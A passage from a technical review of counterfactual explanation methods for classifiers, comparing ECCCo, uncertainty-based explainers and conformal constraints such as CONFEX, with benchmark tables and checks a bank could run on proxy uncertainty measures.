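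One test of the uncertainty estimates compared real breast-cancer records with random numbers from a normal distribution. The entropy of a single ordinary network didn't distinguish the two, but the entropy of an adversarially trained ensemble of 50 networks clearly did. This test can't separate the effects of ensembling and adversarial training because it introduced both at once. A second experiment, on images of digits, varied them separately. The realism of the counterfactuals, measured by the autoencoder ratio IM1, improved until the ensemble had about ten members and then levelled off. Adversarial training also improved realism, but the explanations changed more of the image.

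The table gives the mean IM1 for 100 test inputs, averaged over ten random seeds. Lower is better.

| | Digits | Breast cancer | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| Prototype method | 1.12 | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| Schut and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Their method scores best on all three data sets. It doesn't use an autoencoder, so its good scores can't come from optimising the measure used to evaluate it. But its changes were about twice as large as the attack's on the two tabular data sets and 2.7 times as large on digits, so some of its advantage over the attack may come from moving further into the desired class. IM1 is also a weak measure of realism, and the digits have rough strokes because the search changes single pixels.

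### Different explanations with the same label

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show what can happen when a model's uncertainty estimates are poor. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits without trying to improve its robustness or uncertainty estimates. Then they used three explainers to turn a nine into a seven.

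Three methods each changed an image of a nine into one that the network gave a very high probability of being a seven. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine, and Schut and colleagues' method returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches within the output of a generative model, returned a much more convincing seven.

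Agreement with the model's label therefore can't show which of the three images explains the network best. Altmeyer and colleagues call this agreement fidelity, and every valid counterfactual has full fidelity because the model itself assigns the label. The model's predicted probabilities don't distinguish the images either. REVISE's seven is the most realistic, but its appearance depends partly on the generative model. A developer who saw only that image might conclude that the network has learned what sevens look like, although the network classifies the barely altered nine as a seven just as confidently.

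Altmeyer and colleagues propose faithfulness as the missing criterion. They write p_θ(x | y') for the distribution of inputs that a model with weights θ has learned for the desired class y'. An ordinary classifier outputs the probability of a class given an input, so they need another way to get the probability of an input given a class.

### A distribution from the classifier's scores

They borrow the method from energy-based models, which assign each input a number called its energy and treat inputs with low energy as likely. The energy for a class is minus the classifier's score for that class before softmax:

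$$E_\theta(x \mid y) = -f_y(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{f_y(x)}$$

To draw samples, they start from a random input and repeat the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y') + \epsilon\, r_j$$

where r_j is random noise. Each step moves the input towards lower energy and then shakes it slightly. After 500 steps, the result counts as an example of what the model has learned about the class. Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance from a set of such samples. Implausibility is the same average for real training examples of the desired class.

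This definition is a problem for ordinary classifiers, because softmax cancels anything added equally to every score. Suppose a bank's classifier gives an applicant with standardised income x a score of x for repaying and 0 for defaulting. The energy for repaying is −x, which falls without limit as income grows, so the formula doesn't define a distribution. If we subtract x² from both scores, every predicted probability stays the same, but the energy becomes x² − x, which implies a normal distribution centred on x = 0.5. So two classifiers can give every applicant the same probabilities but imply different distributions. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either classifier, because its loss depends only on the probabilities.

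ReLU networks can resemble the first version. Their scores are linear far from the data, as Hein and colleagues proved, so the energy can fall without limit if the features have no upper bound.

The sampler also departs from the theory. Altmeyer and colleagues follow a common practice and set the step size and the noise separately. They use ε² = 2 for the gradient step, which under the formula requires a noise level of √2 ≈ 1.41, but they set the noise level to 0.01. With so little noise, the sampler mostly moves toward lower energy, so its samples gather in low-energy regions instead of spreading over the whole distribution.

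A joint energy model avoids the first difficulty. It learns both to classify and to give real examples lower energy than the samples it generates. The second task constrains the part of the scores that classification does not determine, so the learned distribution is no longer arbitrary.

### The energy and conformal terms

Altmeyer and colleagues' explainer, ECCCo, minimises a sum of four terms:

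$$\ell(x', y') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two move the counterfactual toward the desired class and keep the change small. The third lowers the counterfactual's energy, which needs only the gradient of one score, so the search doesn't have to generate samples.

The energy term keeps raising the desired class's score after the model is confident, when the classification loss has little effect. At a probability of 99%, the cross-entropy falls at a rate of only 0.01 per unit increase in that score. With the weight of 0.1 that Altmeyer and colleagues use on every data set, the energy term falls at a rate of 0.1, ten times as fast. They report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless they regularise the energy.

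The fourth term penalises large conformal prediction sets. A label is either in a set or not, and a search by gradients can't work with such jumps. ECCCo therefore gives each label a degree of membership C_y between 0 and 1:

$$\Omega(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_y C_y(x') - \kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 1, memberships of 0.9 and 0.7 produce a penalty of 0.6, and the penalty is zero when the memberships add up to 1 or less. Altmeyer and colleagues chose this method because it works for a classifier with no uncertainty estimate of its own. But conformal coverage doesn't extend to inputs that an explainer searches for, so the penalty provides no guarantee about the counterfactual.

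A variant called ECCCo+ restricts the search to the directions in which the data vary most, as the linear autoencoder does in the income example. To compare the explainers fairly, Altmeyer and colleagues ran all of them until the gradients approached zero, instead of stopping at a probability of 50%.

### Results for different models

The experiments cover three synthetic data sets, three tables and two image collections. The explained models include ordinary networks, joint energy models and five-member ensembles of each. These are the average scores for California Housing, a table of house prices, where lower is better:

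| Explainer | Unfaithfulness, joint energy ensemble | Implausibility, joint energy ensemble | Unfaithfulness, ordinary ensemble | Implausibility, ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.72 | 1.02 | 4.06 | 1.16 |
| Schut and colleagues' method | 1.61 | 1.13 | 4.02 | 1.20 |
| REVISE | 1.42 | 0.63 | 3.98 | 0.61 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 1.71 | 1.02 | 4.05 | 1.16 |
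| ECCCo without the conformal term | 1.40 | 0.71 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| ECCCo | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.71 | 1.98 |
| ECCCo+ | 1.29 | 0.62 | 3.92 | 1.25 |

For the joint energy ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals are both more faithful and more plausible than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. For the ordinary ensemble, they are 9% more faithful but 71% less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this correct, because an explanation should look implausible if the model has learned something implausible. REVISE scores about 0.6 on implausibility for both ensembles, so someone who saw only its output wouldn't notice that the ensembles differ. It also reached the desired class in only 62% and 74% of cases, compared with at least 97% for the other methods.

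Almost all of ECCCo's gain in faithfulness comes from the energy term. Leaving out the conformal term changes unfaithfulness by 0.01, far less than the variation between runs. For the ordinary ensemble, the energy term alone even reduces the conformal penalty from 0.16 to 0.10, while the conformal term alone reduces it only to 0.14. The results on this data set offer little support for Altmeyer and colleagues' conclusion that minimising predictive uncertainty plays an important role in faithfulness.

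On consumer credit records, the tested data set closest to the bank's, the explanations an applicant would get depended heavily on the model. For the ordinary ensemble, implausibility was 0.99 with Wachter and colleagues' search and 2.16 with ECCCo, and ECCCo's average change was 3.7 times as large. For the joint energy ensemble, ECCCo lowered implausibility from 1.13 to 0.94, and its average change was only a fifth larger.

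On handwritten digits, the explainers hardly differed in faithfulness, with scores between 0.243 and 0.248 for an ordinary network and between 0.248 and 0.250 for a convolutional one. ECCCo's explanations were the least plausible for both networks, while ECCCo+'s were about as plausible as REVISE's.

### Does the faithfulness measure favour ECCCo?

The unfaithfulness metric measures how far a counterfactual is from low-energy samples, and ECCCo searches for low-energy inputs. The metric therefore favours ECCCo to some extent by design, much as scoring with an isolation forest favours counterfactuals generated with the guidance of one.

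The overlap isn't complete, because low energy at a point doesn't guarantee a short distance to the samples. In some tests, ECCCo scores worse on the measure than an explainer that doesn't use energy. On the credit records with the joint energy ensemble, REVISE scored 1.05, ECCCo+ 1.08 and ECCCo 1.29. On a synthetic data set of two rings with a single joint energy model, REVISE scored 0.32 and ECCCo scored 0.69, almost the same as Wachter and colleagues' search. However, these averages include counterfactuals that failed to reach the desired class, which on the rings were about half of those from both REVISE and ECCCo.

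The unfaithfulness measure can rate the method poorly, but no result in the benchmark tests faithfulness independently of the energy. The evidence is stronger for joint energy models because their training gives the energy a meaning. For an ordinary network, a high unfaithfulness score may largely reflect the part of the network's output scores that has no effect on its predictions.

A counterfactual can also be perfectly faithful to a model that performs poorly. The networks for German credit applications, for example, were only 51% to 58% accurate.

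### Changing the model instead

The results for joint energy models suggest that a designer who wants plausible explanations should start with the model. However, these models were less accurate than ordinary networks. The gap was about two percentage points on the housing and credit tables. On digits, accuracy fell from 95% to 84%, and on clothing images from 82% to 62%, though ensembles recovered much of the loss. Training is also slower and less stable, because the model has to generate samples as it learns.

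*Counterfactual Training* also changes the model, by feeding counterfactuals back to it during training. Neither method helps explain a network that a bank has already deployed. If the bank retrains the network, applicants whom the old version refused may get a different decision.

### Separate terms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Sokol and colleagues use the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Their explainer climbs towards higher values of

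$$\begin{aligned} &\log p(y' \mid x') - \lambda_1 e^{EU_B} && \text{while } p(y' \mid x') < 0.5 \\ &\log p(y' \mid x') - \lambda_1 e^{EU_B} - \lambda_2 e^{AU_B} && \text{afterwards} \end{aligned}$$

EU_B and AU_B add up the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at random points in a small ball around x'. Using a ball favours counterfactuals in the middle of a region of low uncertainty over those at its edge. The aleatoric term applies only after the search has crossed the decision boundary. Applying it from the start would hinder the search, because a path to the desired class often has to pass through a region where the classes overlap. The exponentials keep the first term from dominating the others, since log p changes very steeply when p is close to zero.

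Neither line has a term for closeness, and Sokol and colleagues try two ways to add one. The uncertainty-only version rewards a high maximum aleatoric uncertainty within the ball, to keep the counterfactual near a boundary. The other version subtracts the counterfactual's Manhattan and Euclidean distances to the original input once the probability has passed 50%.

They tested both on nine tabular datasets, keeping only the continuous features. The explained models were ensembles of 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. The main results use DARE, an ensemble method that regularises the networks' weights to improve the uncertainty estimates. They compared both with Growing Spheres, FACE, CLUE and DICE, which was designed to produce varied sets of counterfactuals. CLUE produced counterfactuals on only one of the nine datasets.

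### Confident far from the data, uncertain within it

Each cell in the next table has two numbers, and lower is better for both. The first is invalidity, which is one minus the ensemble's average probability for the desired class. The second is the distance to the nearest record in a reference population, which Sokol and colleagues use to measure plausibility.

| | FACE | DICE | Uncertainty only | Uncertainty and distance |
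|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.299 / 0 | 0.046 / 0.77 | 0.032 / 780 | 0.014 / 754 |
| Diabetes | 0.436 / 0 | 0.407 / 0.73 | 0.025 / 4.5 | 0.404 / 0.07 |
| Credit (FICO) | 0.396 / 0 | 0.250 / 0.94 | 0.021 / 3.5 | 0.342 / 0.50 |
| Criminal recidivism | 0.427 / 0 | 0.388 / 2.4 | 0.008 / 9.4 | 0.445 / 0.56 |
| Housing | 0.336 / 0 | 0.372 / 1.4 | 0.029 / 29 | 0.338 / 1.8 |

FACE returns real training examples, so its counterfactuals are always at zero distance from the training data, but the ensemble is often unsure about them. The uncertainty-only explainer gets high confidence on every table, but its counterfactuals are much farther from the data.

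The average total uncertainty isn't in the results, but one can work out its limits. If every counterfactual has a probability of at least 50% for the desired class, and m is the mean invalidity, then for two classes

$$2m \;\le\; \text{average total uncertainty} \;\le\; H(m)$$

where H(m) is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities m and 1 − m. For diabetes, this puts FACE's counterfactuals between 0.87 and 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, although they have the best possible nearest-instance distance. The uncertainty-only counterfactuals lie between 0.05 and 0.17 bits at a distance of 4.5. An explainer that used the distance to choose between the two sets would pick the one about which the ensemble is nearly undecided.

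Confident predictions may still be possible near the data. FACE has a threshold for the predicted probability, and a stricter setting might have found training examples with higher confidence. On the breast-cancer data, DICE achieved almost the same confidence as the uncertainty-only explainer at a distance of 0.77, compared with 780 for the uncertainty-only explainer. The latter's counterfactuals were farther away than necessary because its objective did too little to limit distance.

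Sokol and colleagues don't report the epistemic uncertainty of the counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much of the uncertainty in FACE's examples comes from overlapping classes and how much from disagreement between the networks. The total uncertainty of the distant breast-cancer counterfactuals averages at most 0.20 bits, so the epistemic part can't average more than that. The networks therefore disagree little at inputs that seem to lie far outside the data.

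Sokol and colleagues attribute the poor plausibility scores to the measure, which is a distance and so puts an explainer based on uncertainty at a disadvantage. Their scaling can indeed inflate the distance. They divide each feature's difference by its median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues do, then average over the features and halve the result. With ten features, a one-unit change in a feature whose deviation is 0.0001 adds 500 to the distance. On their bank-marketing data, FACE's counterfactuals were on average 203 away from the original inputs, even though FACE returns real records.

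Scaling is a less convincing explanation for the breast-cancer data. FACE's real records were only 2.2 from the original inputs there, so a distance of 780 to the nearest record is extreme even on the same scale. One feature that rarely varies could still account for much of that distance, but a neural network's epistemic uncertainty should be high so far from the data. More likely, the ensemble is overconfident there, as Ulmer and Cinà's results would suggest. If so, the distance is the better warning to the applicant, although it disagrees with the model's own uncertainty estimate.

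Adding a distance term to the loss brought the average distance to the nearest record below 2 on eight of the nine datasets, but the counterfactuals for breast cancer were still 754 away. On those eight, invalidity rose to between 0.18 and 0.49. The distance term in effect traded much of the explainer's confidence for closeness. Sokol and colleagues call this version highly competitive overall, and it also gave the most similar explanations for similar inputs.

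### Does low epistemic uncertainty keep counterfactuals near the data?

Sokol and colleagues propose epistemic uncertainty as a measure of plausibility, and one of their experiments tests this fairly directly. It compares a search that only maximises the probability of the desired class with one that also keeps epistemic uncertainty near zero. The second search does better on plausibility in the aggregated results, but the separate tables are less favourable. With the DARE ensemble, limiting epistemic uncertainty brought counterfactuals closer to the data on three tables and moved them farther away on six.

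On two of the three tables where it helped, the prediction became much less confident. For diabetes, the distance fell from 2.6 to 1.3 while invalidity rose from 0.03 to 0.36. For passengers on the *Titanic*, the distance fell from 64 to 5 and invalidity rose from almost zero to 0.44. Averaging epistemic uncertainty over a ball around the counterfactual worked more consistently, reducing the distance on six tables, but by less than 5% on five of them.

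The effect of such a limit also depends on the choice of ensemble, because the limit can't guide the search if the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. When Sokol and colleagues replaced DARE with a standard deep ensemble, the networks gave such similar predictions that epistemic uncertainty was almost zero nearly everywhere. For diabetes, the searches with and without the limit then produced the same average distance (1.383) and invalidity (0.044). An adversarially trained ensemble also had very little epistemic uncertainty, and most versions of the search gave nearly the same results.

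## How can a proxy be tested or matched to the model before it is used?

Designers sometimes have little choice but to use a proxy for the model they are explaining. A bank, for example, may run a scoring system that it bought years ago, or query one on a vendor's server, and get back only "approve" or "refuse". Sokol and colleagues accept that proxies remain useful for such legacy systems.

Labels alone can't show whether a proxy suits the model. In the example with four loans, the straight line and the Gaussian process with length scale 1 both approve every applicant, so their labels would be the same however many queries were made.

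If the bank has the training records, it can train several models of different classes that reproduce the vendor's labels, and compare the proxy with each model's uncertainty. A proxy that agrees with all of them is safer. If it agrees with only some, the bank needs to find out what kind of model the vendor uses.

### Why agreement on ordinary data can mislead

Suppose the bank can measure the model's certainty and finds a correlation of 0.78 with the proxy across ordinary applicants, the figure Delaney and colleagues reported for trust scores and dropout. But the explainer searches for inputs that score well on the proxy rather than picking them at random, and some score well partly by chance.

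A simple model gives the size of this effect. Let both quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and measure each in standard deviations above its average. For an input with a proxy score of p, the model's certainty then has

$$\text{mean} = \rho\,p, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

About one input in 740 scores 3 or more on the proxy. An input that scores exactly 3 has an expected certainty of 0.78 × 3 ≈ 2.3, with a spread of 0.63. At that score, the proxy overstates certainty by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and about 9% of inputs have a certainty below 1.5.

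That error may be tolerable, but the correlation was measured on ordinary applicants and may be lower for the inputs the search reaches. If it is 0.3, the expected certainty is only 0.9 standard deviations above average, with a spread of 0.95, and about one in six such inputs is less certain than the average applicant.

*CONFEX* measured a similar effect with conformal prediction sets. An explainer can require that a counterfactual's set contain the desired label and no other. The true label of a generated counterfactual is unknown, so for each input *CONFEX* instead picked the closest real house record in the test set that met the same requirement and checked that record's true label.

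The sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. On ordinary test data, they did so 92% of the time for a neural network and 94% for a random forest. On records picked the way a counterfactual search would pick them, the figures fell to 71% and 53%. These are averages of two runs, and the network's figure varied by about 10 percentage points.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a single label. With two classes, a set that contains both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the other sets. If half the sets contain one label, the rest contain both, and overall coverage is 92%, the single-label sets are right only 84% of the time. Picking the closest record probably lowers the figure further by favouring records near the decision boundary.

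### Comparing the proxy and the model on counterfactuals

Four checks can reveal a mismatch before the bank gives anyone advice. Separate studies support the individual checks, but none tests all four together.

The bank first generates counterfactuals for a few hundred refused applicants and computes the proxy and an estimate of the model's uncertainty for each. If the measured correlation between the two is 0.78, the true correlation could lie roughly anywhere between 0.52 and 0.91 with 20 counterfactuals, but only between 0.72 and 0.83 with 200.

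Some of these counterfactuals should come from a search that doesn't use the proxy. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.78, the correlation falls to 0.39 among inputs that score at least 2 on the proxy, because their scores vary so little. A low correlation among accepted counterfactuals therefore shows that the proxy is of little use for choosing between them, but not that it is bad in general.

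The result also depends on how the bank estimates the model's uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues compared aleatoric uncertainty with the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour on ten data sets. The correlation should be negative, because aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes overlap, and inputs there have unlike neighbours close by. The average rank correlation was −0.69 when they estimated uncertainty from nearest neighbours, −0.40 from distances to the centre of each class, and −0.18 from the entropy of the trees in a random forest. On one data set of radar signals, the correlation was −0.61 with nearest neighbours and +0.30 with the forest.

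Zhu and colleagues conclude that local estimators are better for deciding when to offer a counterfactual. But the nearest-neighbour estimator uses much the same information as the distance it agrees with so well. For a bank that runs a random forest, the weak correlation of −0.18 is better evidence about the proxy. All these figures are for the original inputs, so the bank would still have to repeat the comparison on counterfactuals.

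The housing results in *CONFEX* come closer to that comparison. They include a LOF score, which runs from −1 for outliers to 1 for typical inputs, and a stability score. The stability score is the model's average probability for the desired class at random points around the counterfactual, minus the standard deviation of those probabilities. A single-network version of Schut and colleagues' method had a LOF of −0.98 and a stability of 0.46, while the closest possible counterfactuals had a LOF of 0.38 and a stability of 0.06. Across six explainers, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.46, so the neural network tended to be more confident around the counterfactuals that LOF rated worse.

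Six averages are weak evidence. The stability score also covers a large neighbourhood, with a radius of about a third of each feature's range, which is much farther than most of the counterfactuals had moved. A bank should use a smaller neighbourhood to assess the counterfactual itself.

### Exchanging the explained model

For the second check, the bank trains a different type of model on the same records and runs the explainer on both models. For applicants who get the same label from both, it checks whether the explanations change where the models' uncertainty differs.

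If a search uses only predicted labels and a proxy based on the data, two models that agree on every label the search checks will get the same counterfactual. When one model is far less certain about that counterfactual, the proxy has failed as a measure of uncertainty. Similarly, in Altmeyer and colleagues' housing results, REVISE produced about equally plausible counterfactuals for two very different ensembles.

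A change in the explanation isn't enough to pass the check. Many searches start from random points, so the bank should first run the explainer several times on one model to see how much the results vary. It should also check that the explanation changes in the right direction. With a good proxy, the explainer should avoid inputs the second model is uncertain about, even if the first model was certain about them.

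The bank can't replace a vendor's model, but it can test the explainer by running this check on its own stand-ins, which requires no further access to the vendor's system.

### Retraining the model

The third check is to retrain the model and count how many counterfactuals still get the desired label. This matters because a bank may replace its model while an applicant is still acting on a counterfactual from the old one. The count is also evidence of epistemic uncertainty, which is high where equally good models disagree.

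Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) credits the term to Marx and colleagues, who used it for prediction problems in which competing models can make conflicting predictions.

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020), an early study, gives some evidence in favor of proxies. It compared methods that look for the smallest change with methods that also keep the counterfactual where data occur. The second kind required larger changes, but its counterfactuals remained valid more often across different models. Data support therefore seems to carry some information about where models disagree.

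The larger changes may explain part of this advantage. A counterfactual that moves farther often ends up farther past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary doesn't affect it. To check this, a bank could compare counterfactuals that the original model gives the same probability. If those with more data support still remain valid after retraining more often, the proxy adds information beyond the probability.

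Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average size of a change that satisfies two models at once. The limit depends on the models' errors among refused applicants and on how differently they score those applicants, not directly on their overall error rates. A change that satisfies two equally accurate models may therefore have to be much larger than one that satisfies either model alone.

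The bank also has to decide what to vary when it retrains. Changing only the random seed is a weak test, because networks with the same design can make the same mistake. Resampling the records or leaving out some features makes the models more diverse, and adding other model classes makes them more diverse still.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) used mixed sets of models, including linear models, neural networks and decision trees, on one synthetic and five real data sets. Requiring approval from more diverse models could greatly reduce the share of people for whom the search found a valid change within a given budget. In some cases no input is approved by all the models, and in others the inputs they all approve are too far away for the applicant to reach.

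The number of retrained models limits how precisely the check can estimate a counterfactual's survival rate. If 45 of 50 models approve the counterfactual, the estimated rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even if all 50 approve it, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires about 300 models with no failures, which is feasible for logistic regression but takes a lot of compute for large networks.

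Sokol and colleagues define robustness in terms of low total uncertainty around the counterfactual. But none of their six evaluation measures involves retraining the model, so their experiments don't show whether low uncertainty helps counterfactuals stay valid after retraining.

### Judging with a different measure

A search will usually do well on whatever it optimises, so the last check uses a measure that the search did not optimise. Such a measure can be hard to find. For example, four of the six measures that Sokol and colleagues use depend on a distance between inputs, which gives an advantage to any explainer that minimises a similar distance.

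A measure can also influence the results when it is used to choose the settings. *CONFEX* reports its main results for the setting with the best LOF. LOF is otherwise a reasonable measure for evaluating its explainer, which doesn't use LOF in its search. On the housing data, the chosen setting scored 0.72 for the neural network, compared with 0.47 for Wachter and colleagues' search. Other settings with the same 90% target scored as low as 0.42, so the advantage depends on which setting is chosen. Choosing the setting on one group of applicants and reporting the score for another would avoid this problem.

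The bank can use retrained models both to guide the search and to evaluate the results, as long as it uses different models for each. For example, it could use 25 models in the search and keep 25 others for the evaluation. The best measure would be whether people who follow the advice repay their loans, but that takes years to find out, and the bank can observe it only for those who manage to follow the advice.

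### Proxies that fit the model class

If a standard proxy fails these checks, the bank may be able to replace it with one designed for its model. All the options in the table need more than a predicted label.

| Proxy | What the bank needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf counts, for decision trees | The tree and the examples in each leaf | Very low |
| Posterior variance, for Gaussian processes | The kernel, its settings and the training inputs | Grows with the cube of the number of examples |
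| Worst case over nearly optimal models | The weights and the curvature of the loss | One convex optimisation per counterfactual |
| Retrained ensemble | The training data and procedure | One training run per model |
| Distance in a network's internal layer | The outputs of that layer | One search for each other class |
| Local conformal thresholds | Held-out labelled data and a model that a solver can represent | One mixed-integer optimisation per counterfactual |

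**Leaf counts.** In the earlier example, 36 of 40 borrowers repaid in one leaf and nine of ten in the other, so both leaves give an estimate of 90%. With a prior that treats every repayment rate as equally likely, the estimate is 88% for the first leaf, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and 83% for the second, with a standard deviation of 10. If the bank requires the estimate minus one standard deviation to be at least 80%, it accepts counterfactuals in the first leaf (83%) and rejects those in the second (73%). The bank should count borrowers held out of training, since training counts tend to be too one-sided.

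A Gaussian process has a **posterior variance** at every point, so the bank can use the variance formula directly in the search. Suppose it accepts a counterfactual only if the predicted profit minus one standard deviation is positive. At x = 0, the straight line passes, with 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and the Gaussian process with length scale 1 fails, with 0.26 − 0.98 = −0.72. The results differ because the rule uses each model's own prediction and uncertainty. A threshold on the distance to the nearest loan would give the same result for both models, since that distance doesn't depend on the model.

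**The worst case over nearly optimal models.** Instead of training many competing models, *ElliCE* (2026) describes them with a formula. It approximates the set of models whose loss is close to the minimum by an ellipsoid, whose shape comes from the curvature of the loss. Let θ̂ be the best weights, and suppose other weights θ increase the loss by (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). If competing models may have up to ε more loss than the best one, the lowest score that any of them gives to an input z under a linear model is

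$$\hat\theta^\top z - \sqrt{\varepsilon\; z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

For the bank's straight line, z = (1, x) and zᵀH⁻¹z = 1/4 + x²/16, which is the same term as in the line's variance formula. The line predicts a profit of 1 everywhere. If a competing line may have a sum of squared errors up to 0.4 higher than the best, the lowest profit that any such line predicts is 0.68 at x = 0, 0.55 at x = 2 and 0.29 at x = 4. The explainer then ranks x = 0 highest, in the middle of the gap, because the lines do agree most there. Jabbari notes that this approach covers linear models and neural networks that differ only in their last layer, so it leaves out disagreement between model classes.

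**Retrained ensembles.** Jabbari's own method accepts any finite set of models. It first looks for the change that works best against a weighted mixture of them, with equal weights to begin with. Then it raises the weights of the models that are least favourable to the result, and searches again. After T rounds with n models and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap to the best achievable worst case is at most

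$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{T}} + \text{the average error of the searches}$$

Reducing the first term to 0.05 takes about 3,700 rounds with ten models, and only twice as many with a hundred. In the experiments, counterfactuals could become valid before the method reached its target for the gap. The guarantee requires a known limit on how far each search is from the best possible answer. A solver can provide this limit for decision trees, but for neural networks Jabbari uses a local search that can't.

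*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) measures distance in the layer just before a network's output, so the score depends on the network. The method finds a counterfactual for every class except the predicted one, averages the input's distances to them, and divides by the input's distance to the mean of the training data. A low score indicates an unfamiliar input.

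For networks trained on ten classes of photographs, the new score was higher for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one 93.5% of the time, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images. The average for the highest softmax probability was 90.7%. The new score reached 98.7% on house numbers, but on photographs of places it reached 86.8%, below softmax's 88.9%.

These results concern unfamiliar inputs, and the score would need changes before the bank could use it to judge counterfactuals. With two classes, a closest counterfactual lies next to the only boundary, so its score is near zero however familiar it is. The bank could more easily use the score on the applicant's original file to decide whether to offer an explanation.

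### Conformal constraints on the search

The drop in coverage from 92% to 71% came from using one conformal threshold for all inputs. *CONFEX* therefore also divides the inputs into boxes of limited width and calculates a local threshold for each from held-out examples. The explainer then looks for the closest counterfactual whose prediction set contains only the desired label, and rejects any that lies too far from the middle of its box. A mixed-integer solver finds the best solution if one exists.

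The next table gives results for the housing data with a target of 90%. Coverage is measured on real test records picked as before, and distance is the average size of the change in the generated counterfactuals. Box width is given as a multiple of the median distance between two records.

| Box width | Coverage, network | Coverage, forest | Distance, network | Distance, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
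| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 94% | 95% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 84% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 69% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 73% | 45% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| One threshold for all inputs | 71% | 53% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two narrowest widths restore the coverage but make the changes about three to seven times as large as with a single threshold. At a width of 0.20, the benefit disappears. The right width will differ between data sets, so a bank would have to run this test on its own records before relying on the method.

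The formal guarantee applies only to a random person whose features fall in a given box, but the explainer picks particular points within the box. The explainer can also favour boxes whose thresholds happen to be too lenient. Both are the same selection effect on a smaller scale. A guarantee for every input would remove this effect, but *CONFEX* cites proofs that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the inputs are discrete.

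Narrow boxes also need a lot of data. With the usual correction for small samples, a box must contain at least 9 held-out examples to give a usable threshold at 90% coverage, and at least 99 examples at 99% coverage. When the explained model was the random forest, the search failed for every house at the 99% target with the two narrowest widths.

For the neural network with a 99% target and the narrowest boxes, the search returned counterfactuals with a perfect stability score of 1.00, so the network was confident all around them. But their average LOF, an ordinary outlier score, was −1.00, which means every one was classified as an outlier. A bank that checked only the network's confidence would have missed this. *CONFEX* suggests that the method may have settled on outlying examples in the held-out data.
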